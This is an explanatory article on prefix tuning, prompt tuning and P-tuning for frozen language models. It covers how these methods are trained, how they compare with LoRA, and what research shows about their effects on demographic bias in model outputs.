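# Prefix tuning, prompt tuning and the fairness of language model outputs

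## Learned prompts and the fairness of what models write

Prefix tuning and prompt tuning are methods of fitting a large language model to one task, such as flagging toxic comments or summarising product reviews. Both train a short sequence of numerical vectors that goes in front of the user's text, and both leave the model's weights unchanged. The methods date from 2021 and appeal mostly because they save money. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether they also change a model's demographic bias, meaning systematic differences in how its outputs treat or portray people by group, such as gender, race, age or religion.

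### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table in the model maps each token to an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (12,288 numbers in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs the probabilities. A program writes a sentence by repeatedly running the model, picking one token and adding it to the text.

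Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central part is the attention layer, through which one position in the text draws information from others. For each position, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the query as standing for the position that needs context, the key as a label on each token, and the value as the information to pass along. *Transformers for scientific data* (2023), a teaching review for astronomers, compares this to a video search, where the words someone types are the query and the site matches them against the keys, which are the content information attached to each video. Unlike a video search, attention returns a blend of all the values, in which the best matches weigh most.

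In the fragment "The nurse said she", the query at "she" might match the key of "nurse" with a score of 2 and the key of "said" with a score of 0 (invented numbers, ignoring the other words). The layer raises *e* to the power of each score, giving 7.4 and 1, and divides each by their total to get weights of 0.88 for "nurse" and 0.12 for "said". The layer's output at "she" is 0.88 times the value of "nurse" plus 0.12 times the value of "said".

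In a model that writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every later position can therefore draw on whatever comes first, which makes it possible to steer the model from the front.

### Why train a prompt instead of the model

A model gets its weights in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, report that these datasets contain hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens, mostly uncurated text from the internet, and trace many of the stereotypes in model outputs to them. The bias a pretrained model has before it is adapted to a task is called intrinsic bias. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning updates all of the weights. Chat models have usually been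 through several rounds of fine-tuning before release.

Full fine-tuning works well, but it requires a separate copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, at 350 gigabytes each, take about 35 terabytes. One shared copy with a hundred of the small add-ons they proposed takes about 354 gigabytes.

The simplest way to reuse one copy of a model is to write instructions, called a prompt, in front of the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) uses a small example to explain why this can work. Putting "Barack" before a blank makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama", without changing any weights. The right context can steer the model, but it is hard to find. An instruction such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" might guide a human expert, but in the paper's preliminary experiments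 it failed with GPT-2 and BART and worked only with GPT-3.

A learned prompt is one found by an optimisation procedure rather than written by hand. Usually it is a soft prompt, a sequence of continuous vectors that need not match the embedding of any real word. The advantage, as Li, Su and Collier explain in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025), is that the search is not limited to the vocabulary. Prompt tuning trains vectors that join only the input embeddings, while prefix tuning trains vectors that join the keys and values in every layer. P-tuning is prompt tuning in which a small trainable network produces the vectors. In all of these methods the model is frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change.

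Learned prompts have far fewer parameters than the models they steer. Li and Liang trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained 20,480 parameters for a five-token prompt on a model with 11 billion. The same frozen model could process inputs for different tasks in one batch, each preceded by the prompt for its task. But Li, Su and Collier describe prompt tuning as slow to converge and sensitive to its starting values, and Hu and colleagues point out that a prompt takes up some of the length available for the input.

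Learned prompts belong to a wider family, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, whose members all train few parameters. Three others come up repeatedly as points of comparison:

- Adapters are small trainable networks inserted into each layer of a frozen model; in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) they amounted to roughly 0.5–8% of its parameters.
- LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices, which has far fewer free numbers than the original matrix.
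- IA3, from Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, trains vectors that scale the keys, the values and some inner activations up or down.

All three alter computations inside the model and are grouped as "adapter-based methods". LoRA is by far the most common in practice. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues collected 49,982 configuration files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and counted 48,007 uses of LoRA, 100 of IA3, 640 of prompt tuning, 608 of prefix tuning and 448 of P-tuning. The last three, which are learned prompts, made up about one in thirty uses. Researchers still work on learned prompts. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), for example, trains soft prompts on frozen models with reinforcement learning. But most publicly downloadable adapted models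 use other methods, and findings about learned prompts do not necessarily apply to them.

### What can be unfair about an output

"Bias" covers several rather different faults, and which of them a study can detect depends on the kind of output it examines.

A classifier can make more mistakes about some groups than about others. Gallegos and colleagues cite toxicity detectors that misclassify tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English. The harm is that one group's harmless posts are removed more often, even though the classifier's output contains nothing offensive.

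Open-ended text written by models can contain stereotypes. A UNESCO report, summarised in *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, found model-written text that linked women with home, family and children, and men with business, income and careers. Models can also show stereotypes when they answer questions. In one test item used by Taraghi and colleagues, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the model is asked who is bad at math. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that regularly picks the girl is relying on a stereotype.

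*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines a summary as unfair if it under-represents some groups of users whose views are in the source. How much space each group should get is open to argument, and *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) sets out two standards, equal representation and proportional representation. If 70 of 100 tweets come from men and 30 from women, a ten-sentence summary should have five sentences from each group under the equal standard, but seven from men and three from women under the proportional one. A summary can meet both standards only if the groups are the same size, so a fairness result is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used.

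The clearest evidence on decisions comes from audits of hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. On gender, most of the later models favoured women.

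Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models for salary estimates instead and found a gender gap in the opposite direction. The male version of each résumé had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of that gap comes from wording, because the male versions had phrases such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". In a smaller test with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, and in one of four in the senior role.

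The two audits used different models and designs, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to treat a model's bias as a single quantity, since a model could favour women when choosing whom to call and men when estimating pay.

### Group fairness and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. In the notation of Gallegos and colleagues, |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups, where M(G) is the statistic for group G and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments that mention Christians and 12% of those that mention Muslims. If the statistic is the false positive rate and the tolerance is 2 points, the classifier fails because the gap is 8 points. The same classifier might pass under another statistic, such as overall accuracy. Equality between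 large groups can also hide inequality within them, for instance between Black women and Black men.

Counterfactual fairness works on single texts. It requires the output to stay the same, within a tolerance, when only the group term in the input changes. The standard example comes from Garg, Perot and colleagues, whose *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) reports a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. (Strictly, they call the word-swapping version counterfactual token fairness, since it changes words in a text and makes no claim about changing a person's identity.)

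Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the output. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier forced to score them alike would either miss the insult or flag the harmless phrase. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and leave it to the evaluator to exclude them, which takes judgement about each task and culture.

Neither standard implies the other, so a study that reports only one measure can't establish the other. If "Muslim" occurs only in a test set's comments on news and "Buddhist" only in its comments on travel, a classifier that gets every one of these comments right has equal error rates. Its scores may still jump when someone swaps the two words, because the test set has no swapped comments. A classifier can also give both comments in every swapped pair the same score but have unequal error rates, because it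 is right about the travel comments and wrong about the news. When Garg and colleagues trained classifiers to close the counterfactual gap, the effects on group error rates were mixed.

### Whether tuning for the task alone changes bias

Li and Liang train a prefix to maximize the probability of the correct output, the same objective as in ordinary fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues train their prompts the same way and choose which version to keep by its score on the task's metric. Neither the training objective nor the selection metric accounts for fairness, so demographic bias in the outputs could rise, fall or stay the same.

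A learned prompt could increase a model's bias, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that words such as "gay" appear relatively often in the comments labelled toxic in training data. A prompt trained on such data could reduce its loss by relying on those words, which would increase bias. The model's intrinsic bias might instead persist, because the weights stay fixed and the prompt is tiny. Or the prompt might make the model better at the task and more responsive to the content of the text, which would reduce its reliance on stereotypes. Measurement is needed to tell which of these happens. The direction of the starting bias also matters, because a prompt that takes a model from favouring men by one point to favouring women by one point changes its behaviour without changing the size of the bias.

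Even with good measurements, the answer depends on what the tuned model is compared with. In a made-up example, the gap in false positive rates between two groups is 6 points for the untuned model, 8 after prompt tuning, 11 after full fine-tuning and 5 after LoRA. One paper could report that prompt tuning increases bias, another that it is fairer than full fine-tuning, and a third that it is less fair than LoRA, and all three would be correct.

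Only a comparison with the untuned model shows whether bias rose or fell. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues for this comparison with worded prompts, because if the weights stay fixed, any difference in the same model before and after prompting is due to the prompt. The logic is slightly weaker for learned prompts, since the vectors were fitted to training data and a change in bias may come from that data more than from the method. The baseline can also be hard to obtain. GPT-2 could not describe a table on instruction, so it had no sensible untuned output to compare with the tuned one. In recent work, the "untuned" model is often a chat model that its maker has already fine-tuned, sometimes with fairness or safety in mind. The comparison then also tests whether the effects of that earlier training survive.

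Comparing a learned prompt with full fine-tuning helps a developer who will adapt the model anyway and wants to know which method does less damage. If both methods use the same task data, the difference reflects whether training changed a few vectors or all the weights. The comparison cannot show that a prompt is harmless, because both methods may have increased bias.

Comparisons among parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods are even narrower, and ranking the methods doesn't show whether the best one made the base model fairer. Taraghi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each result as a change from the base model before comparing LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning. They did not include full fine-tuning, and they left out prefix tuning because their software did not support it for some of the models.

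## How prefix tuning and prompt tuning are trained for a task

To train a learned prompt, a developer needs a frozen model and a set of examples, each pairing an input x with the correct output y. For a toxicity classifier, x is a comment and y might be the word "toxic". For a summariser, x is an article and y is a human-written summary. Training searches for the prompt P that maximizes the probability the model gives to the correct outputs.

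### The objective

The model produces y one token at a time, so the probability of the whole text is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y | P, x) = log p(y₁ | P, x) + log p(y₂ | P, x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | P, x, y₁, y₂) + …

Training maximises this log-likelihood, summed over all the examples. If y has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.11 = −0.80. Programmers usually flip the sign and minimise the result, 0.80, which they call the loss. Li and Liang use the same formula for both full fine-tuning and prefix tuning.

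The formula has no term for groups, so they affect the loss only through the wording of x and y, and every example has the same weight whoever it mentions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training comments mention Muslims, and that a change to P lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 900 comments but raises it by 0.05 on each of these 100. The total loss falls by 9 − 5 = 4, so training favours the change even though the classifier gets worse on comments that mention Muslims. Some researchers add a fairness term that would penalise such a change.

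### Prompt tuning

In the method of Lester and colleagues, the model first looks up the embeddings of the n input tokens, which form a matrix X with n rows and e columns, where e is the length of one embedding. The prompt is another matrix, P, with p rows and e columns. Stacking P on top of X gives [P; X], a matrix with p + n rows, which the model then processes as usual. Training changes only the p × e numbers in P.

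Their frozen model was T5, a Google model family in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They had the model classify text by writing the label as a word. The original T5 models had learned in pretraining to fill gaps in damaged text, and their outputs always began with a special marker. When these models were frozen, several of the mid-sized ones never learned to write a valid label on many tasks and scored 0%. More pretraining on ordinary text fixed the problem.

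The starting values of P also matter, at least for small models. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the task's own labels. Starting from the labels worked best, but the differences disappeared at 11 billion parameters. Most models did much better when P had 20 vectors than when it had one, and gained little from more than 20, though the largest model did well with only one.

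A trained soft prompt is hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector, they found clusters of similar words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole did not form an instruction. About a fifth of the yes-or-no questions used to train one set of prompts concerned nature and science, and those prompts often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their closest words. These words hint at a topic, but a developer can't check such a prompt for stereotypes by reading it and has to test the model's outputs instead.

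### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning skips the embeddings and supplies trained keys and values directly to every attention layer. *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2023), which applies the method to translating questions into database queries, gives the formula in its plainest form. If a layer has computed keys K and values V for the input, prefix tuning replaces them with

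K′ = [P_K; K] and V′ = [P_V; V],

where P_K and P_V are the trained rows for that layer. Attention then works as before on the longer lists.

In the earlier example, the query at "she" matched the key of "nurse" with a score of 2 and that of "said" with a score of 0. If we add one prefix position whose trained key scores 1, the exponentials become 7.4, 1 and 2.7, and the weights are 0.67 for "nurse", 0.09 for "said" and 0.24 for the prefix. About a quarter of what the layer passes on at "she" therefore comes from a vector learned in training rather than from the sentence. The same prefix is present for every input, but its weight varies because each query matches the trained key differently.

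Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results. Preliminary runs were very sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step) and to the starting values. So they trained a smaller matrix P″ and a feed-forward network, which together produce the prefix:

P[i] = MLP(P″[i]) for each position i.

Each row of P″ had 512 numbers when the task was describing tables and 800 when it was summarising. The network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), expands row i into all the keys and values for position i across the layers. After training, the developer computes the prefix once, saves it and discards the network.

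GPT-2 small makes the sizes concrete. It has 12 layers, vectors of width 768 and about 124 million weights. With 16 positions, the counts are:

- prefix tuning: 12 layers × 2 (key and value) × 16 positions × 768 = 294,912 numbers, or about 0.24% of the weights;
- prompt tuning: 16 positions × 768 = 12,288 numbers, or about 0.01%.

The auxiliary network is far bigger than the prefix it produces. One position needs 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers, so if the network's inner layer has 512 units, its last layer alone has about 9.4 million weights. Published counts of "trainable parameters" sometimes include this network and sometimes include only the prefix kept after training. The parameter count is also a poor guide to what a method can do. LoRA with matrices of width 8, applied to two 768-by-768 weight matrices in every layer, trains 294,912 numbers, exactly as many as a 16-position prefix contains.

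*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that prompt tuning is a special case of prefix tuning in models that write from left to right, such as today's chat models. In these models, the prompt positions can draw only on each other, so the keys and values they produce in each layer are the same for every input. Storing these keys and values and supplying them as a prefix would give identical outputs, as long as the input tokens kept their position numbers. The proof fails for encoders with two or more layers in which every position can draw on every other, because the prompt's keys and values then change with the input. T5, the model on which Lester and colleagues developed prompt tuning, has such an encoder, so the result does not apply to it.

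In Li and Liang's experiments with GPT-2, training only the prompt embeddings worked less well than full prefix tuning. With ten trained prompt positions, the model's descriptions of restaurants scored 62.2 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with reference texts. Full prefix tuning scored 69.7.

### P-tuning and P-tuning v2

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced P-tuning in *GPT Understands, Too*. In this method, the trained vectors can also go between parts of the input. To get a model to complete "The capital of Britain is", they keep "Britain" and replace the words around it with trained vectors. They were concerned that word embeddings are far apart after pretraining, so a search that starts at random and moves in small steps may get stuck. They also thought the vectors in a prompt should depend on one another, as words in a sentence do. They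 therefore generated the vectors with a small network, in which a bidirectional LSTM processes the prompt in both directions and a two-layer perceptron processes the result. As with Li and Liang's network, only the output is needed after training.

The P-tuning paper reports results from two set-ups. The model was frozen for a test of factual knowledge, but its weights were trained together with the prompt for SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. Only the factual test therefore measures how P-tuning performs with a frozen model.

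P-tuning v2 (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) is, despite its name, a version of prefix tuning. The trained vectors go into every layer, and the auxiliary network is optional because it helped on some datasets but made no difference or did slight harm on others. Simple classification worked best with fewer than 20 positions, and harder labelling tasks with around 100. For the same number of vectors, putting them in layers near the output worked better than putting them near the input, and on one task using only layers 17 to 24 of a 24-layer model came close to using all of them. For classification, P-tuning v2 also replaces the label word with a newly trained output layer, so a biased result from such a classifier could come from that layer as well as from the prompt.

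### One training run

In *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023) trained prompts that make OPT and LLaMA, two families of open models from Meta, label a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral.

The prompt has eight vectors. Each begins as the embedding of the start-of-text token, and training adjusts an offset that is added to it. The prompt contains no written instruction, so at the start of training nothing in it indicates that the task is to judge sentiment.

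In the forward pass, the program puts the eight vectors in front of a training text, runs the model, and reads off the probability of the correct label word. Say the text is favourable and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30. The loss is then −log 0.30 = 1.20. In the backward pass, the program works out how the loss would change if each number in the prompt were slightly larger. These rates of change make up the gradient. In its simplest form the update is

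P ← P − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to P),

where η is the learning rate. Tian and colleagues used AdamW, a common refinement that adjusts the step for each number. The model's weights get no update. After one step "positive" might have a probability of 0.34 and the loss would be 1.08. The program repeats this over many batches of examples.

Training takes more computation than the parameter counts suggest, because the gradient has to travel back through all the frozen layers to reach the prompt. A pass over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with Li and Liang's small prefix and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning.

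Training too long can fit the prompt to quirks of the training examples. Tian and colleagues therefore monitored the loss on separate evaluation data and, after the first 2,500 steps, stopped training as soon as it was higher than each of the previous five readings. Lester and colleagues instead trained for 30,000 steps and kept the version that scored best on the task's development data. They used a learning rate of 0.3, which was 300 times the rate they used for full fine-tuning.

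Because prompt tuning is unstable, Tian and colleagues ran the procedure 15 times for each model and dataset, each time with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). They kept the five prompts with the highest validation accuracy and averaged their bias measurements. Averaging is better than relying on a single prompt, whose bias might be due to chance. But they still selected prompts only by accuracy, so a prompt with 88.0% accuracy and a small gap between groups would rank below one with 88.3% and a large gap.

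### Automatic search for worded prompts

Some learned prompts consist of ordinary words, which can't be adjusted in small gradient steps, so a program has to search for them. It starts with candidate wordings, which it may take from a text collection, build from word swaps chosen using the gradient, or get from a second language model. It then puts each candidate in front of a set of labelled examples, runs the frozen model and counts how often the answer is right. It keeps the best candidates, makes new variants of them and repeats the process until the score stops improving. Small changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy. In one factual test reported in *GPT Understands, Too*, a prompt asking which country a place is in got 31.4% of answers right, and adding the single word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%. The score is again task performance, so this kind of search doesn't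 account for demographic bias any more than gradient training does. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes combining the two approaches by starting a soft prompt from the wording that a search has found and then training it further.

### How well learned prompts did in 2021

The early results were very good for such small add-ons. On the restaurant descriptions, Li and Liang's prefix for GPT-2 medium scored 69.7 on BLEU, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning and 66.3 for adapters with the same number of parameters. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 points on average. It did less well at summarising news with BART, a model from Facebook, where it scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A larger prefix scored 36.05, still below the 37.25 for full fine-tuning.

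Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE with a model of 11 billion parameters, but fell behind it with smaller models. In the experiments for P-tuning v2, BERT-large, a Google model with 335 million parameters, answered 67.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly after prompt tuning, 75.8% after P-tuning v2 and 77.7% after full fine-tuning.

Lester and colleagues found in 2021 that learned prompts did comparatively well on material unlike their training data, a result that bears on fairness. When they trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. They suggest that a prompt has less room to memorise particular words and accidental correlations. If that is right, a toxicity classifier made by prompt tuning might rely less on words such as "gay". But none of these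 tests measured demographic bias, and full fine-tuning did better on two of the six unfamiliar datasets.

### Learned prompts and LoRA since 2025

The most direct recent comparison is much less favourable. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model Meta released in 2024, on 27 datasets of language understanding, mathematics and programming. The scores are averages out of 100.

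| Method | Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 80.1 |
| IA3 | 196,608 | 74.7 |
| P-tuning | 53,130,752 | 51.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 50.0 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 45.9 |

The large parameter counts for P-tuning and prefix tuning come from their auxiliary networks. The finished prefix has 32 positions in each of 32 layers, with a key and a value of width 1,024 at each position, for a total of about 2.1 million parameters.

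The untuned model's scores on the 27 datasets average about 57, so all three kinds of learned prompt made the model worse at its tasks on average. On some datasets the prompts scored zero, mostly because the model gave the same answer to every input. A model that fails this way can look fair. For example, a toxicity classifier that calls every comment harmless has a false positive rate of 0% for every group, so it passes a test of equal false positive rates. A bias result for a learned prompt therefore means little unless the study also reports how well the model did the task with that prompt.

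These scores may partly reflect the training settings rather than the methods themselves. Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for everything, and think the learned prompts would probably need separate settings for each dataset. Lester and colleagues used a rate 6,000 times as high for prompt tuning, though with a different optimiser. The learning rate is a weaker explanation for the prefix tuning scores, because 0.00005 was also Li and Liang's default.

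Prefix tuning can work well on a single task. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) tested models on extracting facts from cancer reports, and accuracy was 97.8% with prefix tuning, 98.1% with LoRA and 66.4% with no tuning. Prefix tuning needed less memory than LoRA (10.7 gigabytes against 14.2) but took nearly two and a half times as long to train.

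*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on English examples and tested them in other languages, where prefix tuning outperformed LoRA by up to 4–6%. This fits the 2021 results on unfamiliar material. However, the comparison limited LoRA to about as many trainable parameters as prefix tuning. LoRA users can choose to train more, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists this flexibility as one of LoRA's advantages.

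*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) argues that the original design of prefix tuning performs poorly on current models because the prefix is confined to the attention calculation. It proposes a version that moves the trained part outside that calculation. This version matched LoRA in tests with few training examples, but the paper calls it a proof of concept. Claims like this generally deserve some caution because, as Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) points out, researchers are under pressure to beat existing methods and may spend less time tuning the methods they compare against.

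The results suggest that learned prompts can match LoRA on some tasks when their training settings are carefully tuned, but fail far more often when they are not. This matters for interpreting the bias studies, many of which train several methods with nearly the same settings.

### How common the methods are

Of the Hugging Face configuration files that Taraghi and colleagues counted, 96% were for LoRA and about 3% were for learned prompts. The count covers only public uploads, so it leaves out prompts that companies train and keep private. Hugging Face's own estimate from June 2026 was higher, with LoRA accounting for 98.4% of the 20,834 model descriptions that mentioned exactly one such method.

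Performance is only part of the reason LoRA is more widely used than prefix tuning and prompt tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as "Standard" and the other two as "Niche". A developer can merge LoRA's matrices into the model's weights, after which the tuned model runs as fast as the original, whereas a prefix or prompt stays in front of every input. Hugging Face suggests that LoRA may also attract users because it is already popular, and so has the most tutorials and the best software support. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can load LoRA add-ons directly, but it can load those made with other methods only if the developer first converts them to LoRA.

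## What a learned prefix can change inside a frozen model

Prefix tuning does not change a model's weights, but the mathematics of attention only partly supports the idea that it therefore leaves the model's biases unchanged. None of the papers that develop this mathematics tests fairness, so any conclusion about bias drawn from them is an inference.

### The prefix as one part of a mixture

An attention layer contains several heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that a prefix changes the output of a head as follows:

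new output = (1 − λ) × original output + λ × prefix term

The original output is what the head would have computed without the prefix, λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and the prefix term is a weighted average of the trained value vectors.

Suppose one position in the text attends to two tokens with exponentiated scores of 3 and 2. The total is 5, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A prefix with an exponentiated score of 5 doubles the total to 10, which reduces the tokens' weights to 0.3 and 0.2 and gives the prefix 0.5. The first token still has 1.5 times the weight of the second, and no prefix can change that ratio as long as the head receives the same token vectors. But the output can change a great deal. If the values of the two tokens are the single numbers 10 and 0, the original output is 6. A prefix with a value of −2 lowers it to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.

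Both λ and the prefix term can vary with the query, but the prefix term does not depend on any other token in the text. With a single prefix position, the term always points in the same direction and only its strength varies. With 20 positions, it is a blend of 20 fixed vectors, which in principle allows more varied changes. But *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) found that prefixes for LLaMA split attention among their positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra positions added little. Longer prefixes can also take more attention, which leaves less of the original output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* describes this as a trade-off between prefix length and input specificity.

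In the fragment "The nurse said she", a first-layer head that gives more attention to "nurse" than to "said" will do so under any prefix. But the prefix can take up so much of the attention that "nurse" hardly affects the head's output.

### Eliciting old skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. They tested this on small transformers they had trained on digit puzzles, so they knew which skills each one had.

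A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with prefix tuning it scored 0%. The head had learned to attend to the small digits first, and a prefix could not reverse that.

Another model, with four heads, learned four tasks in equal proportions: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so without a prefix it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%, while accuracy on the others fell to almost zero. Petrov and colleagues think that the layer computes all four answers in parallel, and that the constant shift from the prefix selects which one the rest of the model outputs.

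They then tried new tasks on a 40-layer model with the same four skills. With a prefix, the model learned to sort the digits and add one to each, a combination of two old skills, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires counting. The number of parameters was not the problem, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

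These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. They wrote in 2023 that prefixes "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns, but Petrov's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, says only that prefixes "may not be able to learn" them.

More recent experiments are consistent with this. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) pretrained networks to predict flips of coins whose biases varied at random. A soft prompt could make a network predict optimally for one particular coin, but not for a source that might be either of two coins, and a longer prompt did not help. In this view, a prompt works like evidence from extra flips, which can only narrow the possibilities towards a single coin.

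*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a prompt of 256 vectors to make a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a teacher, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics questions, the prompt moved the model's next-token probabilities most of the way to the teacher's, mainly by making the model check intermediate results. The prompt worked mostly because tokens in the answer attended to it directly, and much less because it changed how the model processed the question. The model could presumably already check calculations, so the prompt seems to have elicited an existing skill more than it taught a new one.

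### How a prefix changes later layers

The fixed ratio between tokens holds only if a layer receives the same token vectors as it would without the prefix. Layers after the first receive different vectors, because the prefix has already altered the first layer's outputs.

Petrov and colleagues work out a prefix's effect on two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the attention score between two tokens becomes a scaled-down copy of the original score plus extra terms. One of these terms depends on how well the first layer's prefix contribution matches the key of the token that might receive attention.

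Suppose the original scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and λ was 0.5 everywhere in the first layer. The original scores then shrink to a quarter of their size, which makes them 0.5 and 0. If the prefix contribution has a score of 0 with the first token and 6 with the second, the extra term is also divided by four and adds 0 and 1.5. The new scores are 0.5 and 1.5, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the second token now gets most of the attention.

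Full fine-tuning can still do more. It can change the match between one particular pair of tokens, while the extra term makes a token attract more or less attention from every position in much the same way. A prefix might therefore make "nurse" less prominent to all later words, but it could not easily weaken only the link between "nurse" and "she". Real models also have nonlinear networks between their attention layers, which make a prefix's effects more complicated and harder to predict.

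### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

Other theorems seem to suggest the opposite. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that for any margin of error, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class, given the right prompt for each. The class contains functions whose outputs change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, lists every possible function on the grid, and builds a transformer that contains the whole list. The prompt selects a function from the list. If the input and output are each one number with ten possible levels, the list has 10¹⁰ functions. If each consists of two such numbers, it has 10²⁰⁰. The model therefore has to be enormous, and a smaller margin of error requires a deeper one.

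Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, give a construction that needs no such list. Each prefix position acts as a sample point. Its key marks a place in the input space, and its value stores the target function's output there. An input attends mostly to the nearest sample points, so the head returns a blend of their outputs. One attention head is enough for functions of a single token, and T + 2 layers are enough for texts of T tokens. A longer prefix gives a better approximation without any change to the model.

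The prefix may have to be extremely long, however. If ε is the margin of error and *m* the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie, the paper's bound on the length grows as

ε^(−10 − 14*m* − 4*m*²).

In the smallest case the theorem covers, *m* is 8 and the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound on prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, or more than 10¹¹³. The bound may not be tight, so shorter prefixes might be enough.

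This result does not contradict the one from 2023. Petrov explains in the thesis that the construction changes how the input attends to the prompt, not how the input attends to itself. The construction also depends on weights that Petrov and colleagues chose by hand and consider highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. It is still unknown whether models pretrained on internet text have anything like this ability.

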